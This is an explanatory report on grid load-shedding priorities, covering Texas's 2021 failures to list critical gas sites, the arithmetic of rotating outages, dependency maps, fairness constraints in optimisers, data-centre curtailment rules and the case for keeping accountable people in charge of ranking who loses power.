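The utilities had lists meant to prevent such mistakes, but Texas rules defined critical loads mainly by their importance to public safety and gave hospitals, police stations and waterworks as examples. A gas company that wanted protection had to notify its utility. Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on any list. ERCOT did not foresee the consequences, because the utilities choose which feeders to disconnect.

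Oncor, the utility that serves the state's largest gas-producing region, had 35 critical gas sites on its list when the storm began. It added 168 that week, according to The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts, sparking mid-storm scramble to restore critical fuel supply* (2021). The Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout* reports that the number eventually reached 795. Two other utilities went from 11 sites to 171 and from 2 to 177. Before the storm, the three utilities together had known about 48 of 1,143 critical gas sites.

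Some gas companies told legislators they had never heard of the form for requesting protection. Others interpreted "critical" narrowly and assumed they did not qualify. One state form said that it did not apply to "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from applying. After a similar storm in 2011, a federal inquiry had already recommended that utilities review which gas facilities were critical.

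Grid operators did not have the missing knowledge, so better interviews with them would not have filled this gap. Oncor's chief executive told legislators that he did not know where power stations bought their gas or how it reached them. The gas companies knew their own equipment but not which feeders the utilities would cut. In the Mitchell Foundation's summary, the electricity industry said it had not been told, and the gas industry said it had not been asked.

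Correcting the lists during the storm was difficult. To restore power to a gas site, a utility had to cut an equal amount of load elsewhere, and ERCOT's operators worried that a mismatch would upset the grid's balance. By 17 February, Oncor was so concerned about gas that its chief operating officer decided to switch the whole producing region back on and see what happened. In the Southwest Power Pool's territory, where the cuts were far smaller, two transmission companies contacted gas companies during the storm and either left the gas sites connected or confirmed that the sites had their own generators.

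### How much the shedding worsened the shortage

FERC and NERC say that load shedding "partially contributed" to the fall in gas production, but that the extent of the outages it caused at critical gas sites is unknown. Ice was bringing down power lines while utilities were cutting feeders, and most gas sites were unlisted, so investigators could not separate the two causes.

Their figures suggest that shedding load made the gas shortage worse but did not start it. Over the whole storm, freezing and other direct effects of the weather caused 58 per cent of the fall in gas production across the affected region. Loss of power, including power lost to storm damage, caused 23.5 per cent. Of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble getting fuel, 60 per cent were already having trouble by 14 February, before ERCOT shed any load.

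Some officials made a much stronger claim, including Christi Craddick, who chaired the state agency that regulates oil and gas. She told legislators that production sites could have avoided any problems with frozen gas equipment if they had kept their power. The timing of the failures counts against this, but the loop could still have done harm, because even a modest loss of generation mattered once ERCOT had no reserves left.

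A simple calculation shows why the unknown figure matters to anyone planning for the next storm. Suppose every megawatt of shedding eventually costs f megawatts of generation through lost gas. To cover an initial shortfall of D, operators then have to shed

S = D / (1 − f)

If D is 18,000 MW, an f of 0.05 raises the total to about 18,900 MW and an f of 0.2 raises it to 22,500 MW. Nobody has measured f for Texas, and it would depend on which feeders utilities cut. A complete list of critical gas sites would bring f close to zero.

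### Austin Energy runs out of circuits

Austin Energy, the city's public utility, had a different problem. It had based its load-shedding plan partly on experience from the 2011 storm and divided critical loads into two tiers. Thomas Pierpoint, its vice president of engineering at the time, told the American Public Power Association that staff had "frequently and well-scrubbed" the lists. Software was to rotate the outages among non-critical customers, who would have power for 15 minutes and then lose it for 10.

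In 2021, ERCOT ordered Austin Energy to shed more than 700 MW for three days, according to the Austin Monitor, compared with 158 MW for six hours in 2011. New orders came as often as every 30 minutes, and the utility soon exhausted the list of circuits it had loaded into the software. Every circuit it was willing to cut was already off, so rotating the outages would have meant cutting circuits that served hospitals and public safety facilities.

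Staff then went beyond the plan. They manually cut circuits that the utility normally reserves for automatic underfrequency shedding. They asked downtown businesses to use less power, and many did. They also warned industrial customers that were especially sensitive to outages before disconnecting them. These measures met ERCOT's orders, but about 220,000 customers lost power. People on the disconnected circuits were without it for days, while neighbours on circuits with critical loads never lost it.

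Empty office buildings downtown also stayed lit, which angered the public. KUT's *Austin Energy Says It's Looking At Ways To Make The Next Blackout More Bearable* (2021) reports the utility's explanation that crews have to climb down into underground vaults to switch off some downtown circuits, which was unsafe in the ice. An engineer who inferred priorities from that week's log would mistake this safety constraint for a preference for empty offices over occupied homes.

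### The arithmetic of rotation

Austin's difficulty follows from how many feeders are left once a utility has set some aside. Let s be the share of total load that operators must shed, a the share they reserve for automatic shedding and p the share they protect. If the reserved and protected feeders do not overlap, and operators rotate the outages evenly among the rest, each remaining feeder is off for this fraction of the time:

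s / (1 − a − p)

ERCOT requires utilities to reserve at least 25 per cent of load for automatic shedding. Its orders on 15 and 16 February ranged from 10,000 to 20,000 MW, according to the preliminary findings in FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), which is 14 to 28 per cent of peak load. The share of load that utilities protected is not known for the state as a whole, so the table tries four values:

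| Protected share | Left to rotate | Time off when shedding 14% | Time off when shedding 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 25% | 51% |
| 30% | 45% | 31% | 62% |
| 40% | 35% | 40% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 56% | Impossible |

With 30 per cent protected, a household has no power for about 19 minutes of every hour in the smaller emergency and 37 minutes in the larger one. With 50 per cent protected, operators could cut every remaining feeder and still not shed the required 28 per cent, so they would have to break one of their own commitments.

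Austin's planned schedule of 15 minutes on and 10 off keeps each circuit off 40 per cent of the time. If 45 per cent of load is available for rotation, the schedule can shed at most 0.4 × 45 = 18 per cent of load. That would have met the lower end of ERCOT's orders but not the upper end.

These figures are optimistic because every electric heater on a cold feeder switches on at once when power returns. The feeder then draws more than it did before the outage, so operators have to cut other feeders for longer.

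Operators can also use the feeders reserved for automatic shedding, as Austin and others did. With 30 per cent of load protected, this enlarges the pool from 45 to 70 per cent of load and reduces the share of time each feeder is off in the larger emergency from 62 to 40 per cent. But doing so uses up the automatic reserve. Texas came close to needing that reserve in the first hours of 15 February, when frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. Texas rules allowed generators to disconnect themselves after nine minutes.

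San Antonio's utility had the same problem. Texas Public Radio (2021) reported that it sorts its circuits into those it needs for managing frequency, those with critical loads such as hospitals and military bases, and the rest. One of its managers said that in the storm it could rotate outages only among "what's left over after that".

In the table, raising the protected share from 30 to 40 per cent adds about 11 minutes per hour to everyone else's outages when operators shed 28 per cent. Whoever approves additions to the protected list should see that figure next to the request.

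Some measures shorten the list without giving up any vital load. If a hospital draws 4 MW from a 10 MW feeder, protecting it also protects 6 MW of homes and shops. Splitting the feeder lets operators include those 6 MW in rotating outages. Austin Energy has doubled its number of circuits in a decade, partly by splitting existing ones, according to KUT's *Austin Energy says it's trying to better target who gets power shut off* (2021). Smaller circuits also help operators shed closer to the amount ordered. If they must shed 1 MW and their smallest circuit draws 1.5 MW, the extra 0.5 MW means about 100 homes lose power unnecessarily.

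The City of Austin reports that the utility is also enlarging the group of circuits it can cut manually, starting with the changes that add the most capacity soonest. Austin Energy (2022) encourages critical customers to obtain backup power. A site with a reliable generator can do without grid protection until its fuel runs out.

### Loads that depend on other loads

An ordinary priority list ranks each feeder separately, so it cannot record that a feeder matters because others depend on it, as they did on the gas sites. A dependency map records this in a diagram or table that links each load to whatever it needs, such as water, fuel or communications, and to whatever needs it.

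Suppose the factory feeder in the four-feeder network also supplies a gas compressor, and a local power station with an output of 6 MW depends on that compressor. Supply is 16 MW, of which 10 MW comes from elsewhere. The physical limit now depends on the decision itself:

Σ Pᵢxᵢ ≤ 10 + 6 × x(factory)

Demand is 20 MW, so the operators are 4 MW short. A controller without the map cuts the factory, the lowest-ranked feeder, and frees 5 MW. That stops the compressor, so the power station runs out of gas and supply falls to 10 MW. The three remaining feeders need 15 MW, so the controller has to cut the housing as well, for a total of 13 MW. A controller with the map cuts only the housing, for a total of 8 MW.

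The map makes it possible to calculate what cutting a feeder really gains:

net relief = load cut − generation lost as a result

For the factory feeder this is 5 − 6 = −1 MW, so cutting the feeder makes the shortage worse. Operators would want it on even if they gave the factory no weight.

Gas stored in pipelines can keep a power station running for a while after a compressor stops, so the map should also show how long each link takes to fail. If the pipeline holds enough gas for three hours, operators could safely cut power to the factory for one hour in a rotation.

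A map can also deal with loads that become critical during the emergency. In Texas, some gas sites that nobody had considered critical became so when others froze. Suppose two compressors, A and B, can each supply the power station. The rule is

x(A) + x(B) ≥ 1

where x is 1 if the compressor has power and works. While both work, operators can cut either one. If A freezes, x(A) becomes 0 and the rule forces the controller to keep B on, without anyone having to edit a list in the middle of a storm. The controller does need to learn that A has frozen, and in Texas that information reached the utilities by telephone, if at all.

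The map has to extend beyond the electricity network because operators of other networks set their own priorities. When gas is short in Texas, homes come first and power stations have traditionally ranked much lower. Shortly before the storm, a voluntary council of gas and electricity companies advised the state's gas regulator to move power stations up to second place. During the storm, gas-heated homes kept their supply, while some power stations without guaranteed supplies went short. Each industry's ranking was defensible on its own, but together they left power stations with too little fuel.

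### Priorities that change with time

A backup generator makes a load less urgent until the fuel runs out. Suppose the hospital now has a generator with 24 hours of fuel, while the water pumps have no backup. The weights are the ones that reproduced a strict ranking earlier: 8 per megawatt for the hospital, 5 for the pumps, and 1 each for the housing and the factory. If there is a 5 per cent chance at any time that the generator is not working, the hospital's weight should depend on the remaining fuel:

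- while fuel remains: 0.05 × 8 = 0.4
- once the fuel has run out: 8

In a 7 MW shortage, the penalty for cutting the hospital and the factory is now 4 × 0.4 + 5 = 6.6 per hour, less than the 8 for cutting the housing. The controller therefore puts the hospital on its generator for the first 24 hours. When the generator's fuel runs out, the controller restores the hospital and the factory and cuts the housing. The pumps stay on throughout, although a fixed ranking would place them below the hospital.

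This choice can backfire if the shortage deepens. Suppose supply falls from 13 to 6 MW on the second day. The controller used the hospital's generator fuel on the first day to avoid cutting power to the housing, so the hospital's feeder now takes 4 of the 6 MW. That leaves too little for the pumps, and the town loses its water. If fuel remained, the hospital could run on its generator while the grid supplied the pumps.

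A controller that plans ahead can weigh these outcomes. Cutting the housing on the first day to keep the fuel adds 1.4 per hour to the cost, or 33.6 over 24 hours. Having the fuel on a bad second day reduces the cost from 28 to 14.6 per hour, or by about 322 over 24 hours. If the fuel has no other use, keeping it is worthwhile when the chance of such a second day is above about 10 per cent. The controller needs a forecast of how long the shortage will last, and operators in Texas had no reliable one.

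The calculation also requires current data on each site. Before the 2021 storm, Lincoln Electric System had surveyed its customers to find out which had backup generators, according to the American Public Power Association. To vary a site's weight over time, the utility would also need to know how much of the site's load each generator can supply, how many hours of fuel it holds and whether a tanker could reach it on icy roads. When any of these is unknown, it is safer to assume that the generator will soon stop.

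### What automatic shedding disconnected in Britain and Iberia

Utilities can revise a manual plan as an emergency develops. Automatic underfrequency relays act within a second, so any error in the choice of feeders takes effect before anyone can correct it.

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in England. Britain lost an offshore wind farm, part of a gas-fired power station and many small generators almost at once, and frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 Hz. Relays then disconnected about 5 per cent of demand, cutting off roughly a million customers for less than an hour. An inquiry by the energy regulator, Ofgem, found that automatic shedding had stopped the fall in frequency. But the relays had also disconnected Newcastle Airport and small generators on the same feeders. Losing those generators made the net relief smaller than the load cut, as with the compressor.

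The worst disruption was on the railways. Some commuter trains near London shut down because of the low frequency, not because of load shedding, and their power supply stayed on throughout. Many could not restart until a technician arrived. A list of protected feeders could not have helped them, because the problem was a setting in the trains' own equipment.

Shortly before the blackout of 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal were using about 5,000 MW to pump water uphill for storage, according to EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry. That was equal to about 14 per cent of the output of the two countries' power stations. Hardly anyone notices when such pumps stop, so they are ideal loads to cut first in a shortage. The automatic load-shedding relays tripped pumps as well as distribution feeders.

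By then the planners' ranking of loads for disconnection no longer mattered. ENTSO-E lists three large losses of generation in southern and western Spain within 20 seconds, of 355, 727 and 928 MW, for a total of 2,010 MW. EPRI estimates that the two countries had enough reserve to cover a loss of about 2,000 MW. But the collapse came from rising voltage, which load shedding cannot cure, so the hospitals and the pumps lost grid power together.

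### New rules and the winters since 2021

Texas's Senate Bill 3 took effect on 8 June 2021, within four months of the storm. It set up a committee to map dependencies in the state's electricity supply chain, including gas, and to update the map every year. The bill also required the electricity and gas regulators to agree on rules for designating gas facilities as critical, and utilities to explain to retail customers how to apply for protection. It called for at least one load-shedding drill each summer and each winter. The gas regulator revised its form to clearly cover production and processing sites.

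Under the bill, a gas facility can be designated critical only if it is prepared to operate in a weather emergency. This condition keeps the list shorter and prevents utilities from reserving power for a well that has frozen. It also gives gas companies a reason to protect their equipment from the cold. The committee updates its map once a year, so utilities also need live reports from gas sites to know which compressors have frozen.

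At national level, NERC later revised its standard for emergency operations to require that shedding plans identify and prioritise critical gas loads, and use automatic-shedding circuits for manual cuts only when the situation warrants it. These two requirements conflict in a deep shortage. As the rotation table shows, protecting gas sites leaves fewer circuits available for manual cuts, and the most obvious way to add more is to use the automatic-shedding circuits.

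The winters since then have been encouraging but have not tested the lists. Grid operators got through severe cold in Texas and much of the South and East in January 2025 without ordering load shedding. In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern left about 4,000 Austin Energy customers without power at its peak, according to Reporting Texas (2026), compared with 170,000 in a 2023 storm and 220,000 in 2021.

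The comparison is weak evidence about load shedding, because most of the outages in 2023 came from ice bringing down trees and power lines, and the utility credits its recent work on equipment and circuits for part of the improvement. At the 2021 rate of about 3 kW per customer, 4,000 customers represent some 13 MW, so Austin did not have to shed anything like 700 MW. No utility has yet had to test whether the longer lists of gas sites leave enough feeders to rotate in a shortage as deep as the one in 2021. A utility could estimate this in one of its twice-yearly drills by simulating an order to shed 28 per cent of its load and counting the feeders that remain.

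## Which decisions should remain with people

Adding a feeder to the protected list lengthens everyone else's outages, so somebody has to decide whether the addition is worth it. That decision is one of four tasks in load shedding, and a utility can divide them between people and machines in different ways:

- Setting the ranking means deciding before a shortage who should lose power first and who should keep it.
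- Carrying it out means opening breakers in that order.
- Departing from it means deciding that the ranking is wrong for the case at hand, as Lincoln's staff did when they shortened their rotation.
- Answering for the result means explaining afterwards why these customers lost power, and accepting correction or a penalty if the reasons are poor.

Texas law partly covers the last of these. Under *Tex. Utils. Code Section 38.076* (Public.Law), the state's utility regulator may examine each load-shedding event afterwards, including whether each utility followed its filed plan, a check that a utility would pass even if the plan it followed was bad.

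Whoever takes on a task needs competence, the ability to do it well, and authority, the right to do it. Accountability is the duty to explain the outcome to others who can impose consequences. One party may have some of these without the rest. In the 2021 storm, Oncor had the authority to choose feeders but did not know which ones supplied gas sites. A software company may understand an optimiser better than anyone else but have no right to decide whose power it cuts. An automated controller can be competent, and a utility can give it authority over the breakers, but it is not accountable, because no regulator can fine it or call it to a hearing.

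### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

Function allocation, the work of deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines, was originally based on which did each task better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed the strengths of each. It said people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from examples and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, calculating and doing many things at once.

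Much of the list is now out of date. Computers store and retrieve far more than people can remember and recognise many kinds of pattern better than people do, and AI systems increasingly improvise and reason from examples. Anyone who divides work this way has to divide it again whenever machines improve.

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale of ten levels, which they developed for undersea vehicles. Seven of the levels are enough to show how it applies to a 7 MW shortage in the four-feeder network:

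| Level | Division of work | In the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | An operator finds a plan and opens the breakers |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options | It lists two plans: cut the housing, or cut the pumps and the factory |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | It recommends cutting the housing |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | It cuts the housing once the operator agrees |
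| 6 | The computer acts unless the person objects in time | It cuts the housing after 60 seconds |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person | It cuts the housing and reports this |
| 10 | The computer acts without involving anyone | It cuts the housing, as an underfrequency relay would |

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that a system can have a different level of automation for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The refinery controller that trips motors within 80 milliseconds is highly automated in all four, but its operators write the priority list it uses.

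That example also shows that the scale describes who acts during the shortage but not who set the ranking. A relay at level 10 may follow an order of disconnection that a public body debated for a year, while an adviser at level 4 may rely on weights that nobody outside the software company has seen. An operator with a minute to approve the adviser's plan will not discover those weights, so requiring a person's approval doesn't ensure that people have set the priorities.

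### How nuclear plants decide when to rely on operators

Nuclear engineers have a working rule for one part of the problem, which is whether there is enough time for a person to act. German practice is simple: automatic systems must control the accidents that a plant is designed to withstand for the first 30 minutes, without any help from operators. In the United States, designers compare two times for each action:

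margin = time available − time required

If operators cannot act in the time available, designers have to automate the function or change the plant. The time available runs from the start of the event until the plant would exceed a safety limit. The time required includes noticing the alarm, working out what has happened, deciding what to do and doing it. The US standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 gives minimum times that designers should allow for diagnosis and action. Where operators back up a digital protection system, US regulatory guidance calls for closer review if the margin is under 30 minutes, and crews have to demonstrate their timing in a simulator.

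Entergy's manual procedure in Louisiana would have failed this test. The overload fell below the threshold 33 minutes after the instruction arrived, three minutes over the limit, even though the transmission control room had taken over partway through. A utility could check its own procedure beforehand by timing its staff in a drill. If they take too long, it could use software to prepare the switching, so that an operator only has to confirm it.

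The nuclear rule is useful because anyone can check it with a clock, but it applies only to carrying out a plan or departing from one. It does not cover ranking the priorities, which happens months before the event, when time is not scarce.

### The argument from accountability

Three arguments support keeping people in charge of some of these tasks. The argument from accountability concerns the ranking:

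1. A ranking of users determines who suffers serious harm in a shortage.
2. Whoever determines this should be answerable to the people affected.
3. People and institutions can be answerable, but a program cannot.

It follows that an answerable person or institution must set the ranking.

A company can answer for a program's ranking, as a carmaker answers for its brakes, but it must be able to give reasons for that ranking. To do so, it must know what the ranking is and be prepared to defend it, which amounts to adopting it. Under this argument, a machine may draft a ranking, test it on thousands of simulated shortages and point out its inconsistencies, as long as an answerable body then examines and adopts it. The argument still rules out a ranking that emerges from training and that nobody can state.

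Another objection is that results matter more than answerability. If a program's ranking would save more lives than a human one, insisting on the human one means more people die. This is a good argument when everyone agrees on which outcome is better. Cutting off the housing alone is better than cutting off both the housing and the factory, and no public body needs to deliberate about that. But most disputes are about trade-offs, such as how many cold homes would justify a risk to the hospital. A program can predict the consequences of each answer, but calling one answer "better" assumes a particular way of weighing the homes against the hospital, which is what people disagree about.

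The wrong person can also be held accountable. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* notes that people bear the ultimate responsibility for safety in air traffic management. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. An operator who approves a plan under a deadline should answer for obvious mistakes, such as approving one for the wrong area, but the body that approved the ranking should answer for who was ranked last.

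### The argument from speed

1. Some failures run their course before a person can react.
2. In those cases a machine has to choose which users to disconnect.
3. The choice should still follow priorities that people have set.

People must therefore set the rule beforehand. Underfrequency relays already work this way.

A rule written months in advance may rely on old data. The relays in Britain disconnected an airport and small generators in 2019 because the choice of feeders did not allow for them. A fast computer could improve on this by using live measurements to choose the feeders at the moment of the fault. People would still have to approve the computer's objective and limits in advance, instead of a list of feeders. They would also have to test the objective on many more cases, because its choices are harder to foresee.

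A frequency collapse takes seconds, but rotating outages last for hours or days, so operators have time to think when planning the next rotation. The speed of a collapse is therefore not a reason to automate all load shedding, though supporters of automation sometimes suggest it is.

### The argument from novelty

1. Every written ranking will meet cases that its authors did not foresee.
2. Following it in those cases can cause harm that somebody could have avoided.
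3. People are better than machines at recognising such cases and finding a good response.

People should therefore keep the power to depart from the ranking.

The February 2021 storm supports the first two premises but gives mixed evidence on the third. Lincoln's staff saw that two hours was too long in the cold. But in Texas, a program with a dependency map would have done better than the operators who unknowingly cut power to gas sites. People tend to have context that a program lacks, such as a phone call from a hospital, but a utility can give a program many of the same messages and readings.

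The third premise compares people with machines, so it weakens as machines improve. The argument from accountability does not weaken, because even a program that handled every unforeseen case better than the best operator would be accountable to nobody, and the people affected by its decisions could remove it only through the institution that installed it.

Evidence of such skill will accumulate slowly in load shedding, because deep shortages are rare and tests cannot include unforeseen ones. Until there is enough, a sensible rule is to let whoever is more capable depart from the ranking within limits set by the accountable body. Shortening a rotation from two hours to one leaves the ranking intact, so operators or a program could do it and record the reason. Cutting power to a protected clinic to spare a factory changes who is protected, so that decision should go to someone with the authority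 to change the ranking, or follow a rule they have approved for when they cannot be reached.

### Why ranking users is a public question

Minimising the total load cut favours some users over others, though engineers may feel that it avoids taking sides. Suppose two districts, East and West, each draw 10 MW, and an overloaded line needs 4 MW of relief. Each megawatt cut in East relieves the line by 1 MW, but a megawatt cut in West relieves it by only 0.5 MW. The smallest total cut is therefore 4 MW, all of it in East.

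| Rule | Cut in East (MW) | Cut in West (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total load cut | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Equal shares | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |

Sharing the cuts equally raises the total cut by a third. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a loss of efficiency the price of fairness. People in East could reasonably object to losing 40 per cent of their supply every time because of where a line runs, while people in West could object to cutting off more homes than necessary. Knowledge of power flow does not settle which objection should prevail.

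Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023) argue in *Fairly Extreme* that sharing outages fairly always raises the total. This is true when the location of a cut matters, as it does here. In a general shortage of generation, cutting 1 MW in West relieves the shortage as much as cutting 1 MW in East, so cutting 2 MW in each covers a 4 MW shortage without raising the total. Sharing outages fairly may therefore add little to the total in the long rotating outages where households notice fairness most, though switching whole feeders still makes exactly equal shares difficult.

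Even people who agree on equal treatment have to choose what to equalise. De Carvalho and colleagues review notions of fairness that range from egalitarian to merit-based. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) proposes a "grid Gini coefficient", adapted from the measure of income inequality, to compare the cuts at different buses. *Fairly Wired* (2025) objects that most methods work at this level and are often unfair between households. If two districts each lose 27 per cent of their load, the cuts are equal between districts, but in each one about a quarter of the homes lose all their power and the rest lose none. The paper aims for a leximin division, which gives strict priority to whichever household has had the least, making it as well off as possible before turning to the next worst-off, and so on.

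Operators review their load-shedding procedures after major incidents but do not evaluate them for fairness to consumers, according to *Emergency load shedding to enhance resiliency considering operator and customer equity* (Bataduvaarachchi, Alexander and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes an alternative to the Southwest Power Pool's method of dividing load cuts.

### Fairness limits in an optimiser

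Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, turn fairness into constraints. Let sᵢ be the fraction of load cut at bus i, and N the number of buses. Their program minimises generation cost plus a large penalty on load cut, subject to the physical limits and three fairness conditions:

- sᵢ ≤ γ × (average of all the s values), so no bus is cut by more than γ times the average
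- |sᵢ − sⱼ| ≤ δ, so no two buses differ by more than δ
- Σ sᵢvᵢ ≤ ε for each community feature, where vᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 for that feature at bus i

The team tested the method on an artificial network of 73 buses placed on a map of the area between Los Angeles and Las Vegas. They used data on five features of the communities there: disability, language, minority status, transport and housing type. No bus could lose more than 40 per cent of its load. The cuts became more even as the team reduced δ, but the team warns that setting δ to zero may be uneconomical or may leave no solution that meets the other fairness conditions.

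The condition on community features becomes stricter as a shortage deepens, because it limits the total burden on places with high scores and not the difference between them and other places. Suppose ten buses all have a score of 0.3 and the program cuts each by 10 per cent. The sum is 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3. In a shortage twice as deep, equal cuts of 20 per cent give 0.6. With ε at 0.5, the second plan would violate the condition although it treats all ten buses alike. Limiting the average score, weighted by the cuts, would avoid this.

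Solving the full problem took about 6 seconds, too long for the fastest emergencies. Zhou and colleagues noticed that only a few constraints determine the answer in each case. They solved the problem for 2,500 combinations of load at two buses and found only seven patterns of active constraints. They then trained a neural network to predict the pattern, and it was 99.46 per cent accurate on the six constraints that varied. Once the pattern is known, the program only has to solve a set of linear equations, which took 0.0003 seconds, about 20,000 times faster.

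Accounting for fairness can therefore be fast enough for real-time use, though the test varied the load at only two of the 73 buses and did not include failed lines. A wrong prediction could produce a plan that breaks a limit, so the controller should check each plan before acting on it. The program cannot supply γ, δ and ε, which determine how much extra load the utility will cut for the sake of equality, and someone has to defend those values to the public.

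### Schemes that use data about communities

In *Adaptive Under-Frequency Load Shedding in Power Systems with Socio-Technical Criticality Functions*, Aghajan, Jimenez Aparicio and colleagues (2024) apply similar data to automatic shedding. They reason that features such as age and income affect how well people can prepare for an outage and adapt to it. The controller sheds blocks of load in an order set by criticality values meant to reflect such features. The team tested this on a simplified model of Quebec's grid, with 20 blocks in Montreal and 20 in Quebec City, and compared it with cutting the two cities in proportion to their load and with cutting them equally.

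The results are mixed. After the loss of one generator, the scheme's criticality-weighted load shed was 0.94, 20 per cent lower than the proportional method's 1.18. But the scheme also shed 11 per cent less load in total, so roughly half of the improvement came from cutting less rather than from better choices about what to cut. After the loss of another generator, the scheme did worse on its own measure, at 2.6 compared with 2.3 for the proportional method. In the two deepest shortages, both methods shed all 6.5 GW available to shed, so the ranking made no difference.

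The criticality values were only examples, and most of the difficulty is in setting real ones. Aghajan and colleagues suggest using data on how outages affect different groups.

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) uses a simpler safeguard. In a simulated 24-hour shortage, a controller divides power cuts between general customers and a protected group with medical or accessibility needs. When the protected group's losses become too large compared with everyone else's, or its feeders approach a minimum level of service, a fallback rule caps the difference. The rule left the total energy not supplied at 76.51 MWh but reduced the protected group's part from 49.72 to 14.22 MWh and the paper's disparity score from 5.61 to 0.69. These scores are consistent with a ratio of the two groups' losses, each adjusted for group size, if the general group is about three times as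 large.

The improvement looks dramatic partly because the original controller's objective disadvantaged the protected group. The test used artificial data and shows that a cap can correct a badly chosen objective, but not that utilities' controllers have such objectives. A cap is still useful because a regulator can set and publish it without understanding the optimiser.

Using personal characteristics at all raises serious objections. A district's average is a poor guide to a particular household's needs, and some people in wealthy areas depend on home ventilators. Some residents would regard a shedding order that used minority status as discrimination, whether it favoured minorities or disadvantaged them. But a utility that collects no such data cannot find out whether its seemingly neutral rule keeps cutting power to the same poor districts. A reasonable compromise is to choose which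 feeders to disconnect using direct evidence of need, such as a register of people who depend on medical equipment, and to use demographic data afterwards to check the results.

### Data centres in Texas

The growth of data centres has forced regulators to decide openly whether these large new users should lose power before everyone else. A 260 MW data centre draws as much power as about 87,000 of the customers Austin Energy disconnected in 2021, at roughly 3 kW each.

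Texas legislated in 2025. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* creates three ways to reduce large loads:

- ERCOT must develop a service that pays users of at least 75 MW to cut demand before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.
- After ERCOT has used all its market services except those that respond to frequency, it may have utilities direct certain large users to run their own backup generators or cut their load. This applies to sites whose backup can supply at least half of their demand.
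- Utilities must be able to curtail customers connected at transmission voltage during load shedding, if these joined the grid after 31 December 2025. Critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities are exempt.

The law allows ERCOT to turn to data centres with backup power before it orders general load shedding, but does not require it to. Once general shedding begins, utilities still have to choose whether to cut off a data centre or a housing area first, because the law does not rank them.

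A July 2026 decision by the Public Utility Commission of Texas went further for data centres that share a connection with an existing power station. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes the case, the first of its kind under the law. Developers wanted to connect a 260 MW AI data centre to a 265.5 MW wind farm that already shared its connection with a data centre of about the same size. They argued that requiring both data centres to shut down in an emergency counted the wind farm twice. The commission disagreed. If only the existing data centre shut down, the new one could use up to 260 MW of the wind power, leaving as little as 5.5 MW for the grid.

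The new data centre must therefore disconnect fully within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT, without compensation. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' warning when it can. The developers also said that rapid shutdowns could damage servers and lose data, but the commission treated this as a commercial risk they had accepted in exchange for faster access to the grid. It will review the conditions after three to five years. The process meets the demand for accountability fairly well, because a named body heard objections, gave its reasons and said when it would reconsider.

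Weber (2026) reported in July, in *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*, that the commission and ERCOT had asked lawmakers to expand their authority after the governor directed them to do more.

### The dispute over PJM's plan

PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, proposed that new data centres of 50 MW or more lose power first in a shortage unless they brought their own generation (Tom's Hardware, *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*). FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026. It found that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The decision left the question largely to the states, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*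 (2026).

These grounds concern authority and equal treatment, not PJM's technical ability to carry out the plan. PJM's ranking was clear and consistent, and an engineer could have encoded it in a controller in September 2026, but the regulator rejected it a month later. Any software that applies such a ranking should record who approved it and let the utility replace it quickly.

Grid operators have since tried other approaches. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reported in November that PJM had proposed to study requests from large users and new power stations together in a one-year review. Other operators' filings covered flexible demand and rules for users who bring their own capacity.

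Contracts offer another basis for ranking. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC addresses arguments on rehearing and requires additional PJM tariff revisions* (2026) describes new transmission services for loads that share a site with a power station in PJM's territory. Some are non-firm, so the grid operator can interrupt them, including an interim service for customers waiting for network upgrades. A data centre that takes the interim service accepts a lower priority in return for an earlier connection, which is easier to defend than a lower priority imposed by someone else.

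A company's agreement to interruptible power does not settle whether its supply should be cut, because the outage may harm others who never agreed to it. A data centre might run a hospital's records or an emergency call system, for example. The label "data centre" doesn't show how much harm a power cut would cause, so a dependency map should include important computing services, just as it includes gas compressors.

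### Legal duties of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing and operating electricity supply. A safety component protects the infrastructure, or people and property, but the infrastructure can function without it. A learned controller that sheds load to prevent a collapse would probably qualify, but an ordinary underfrequency relay would not, because the Act excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

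People must be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it, although having these powers does not guarantee that they will use them well. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Oversight should suit the system's autonomy and context, so for a controller that acts in milliseconds, it would have to consist mostly of approving the rules beforehand and being able to switch the controller off.

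These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so utilities need to check the date in the Act's current text.

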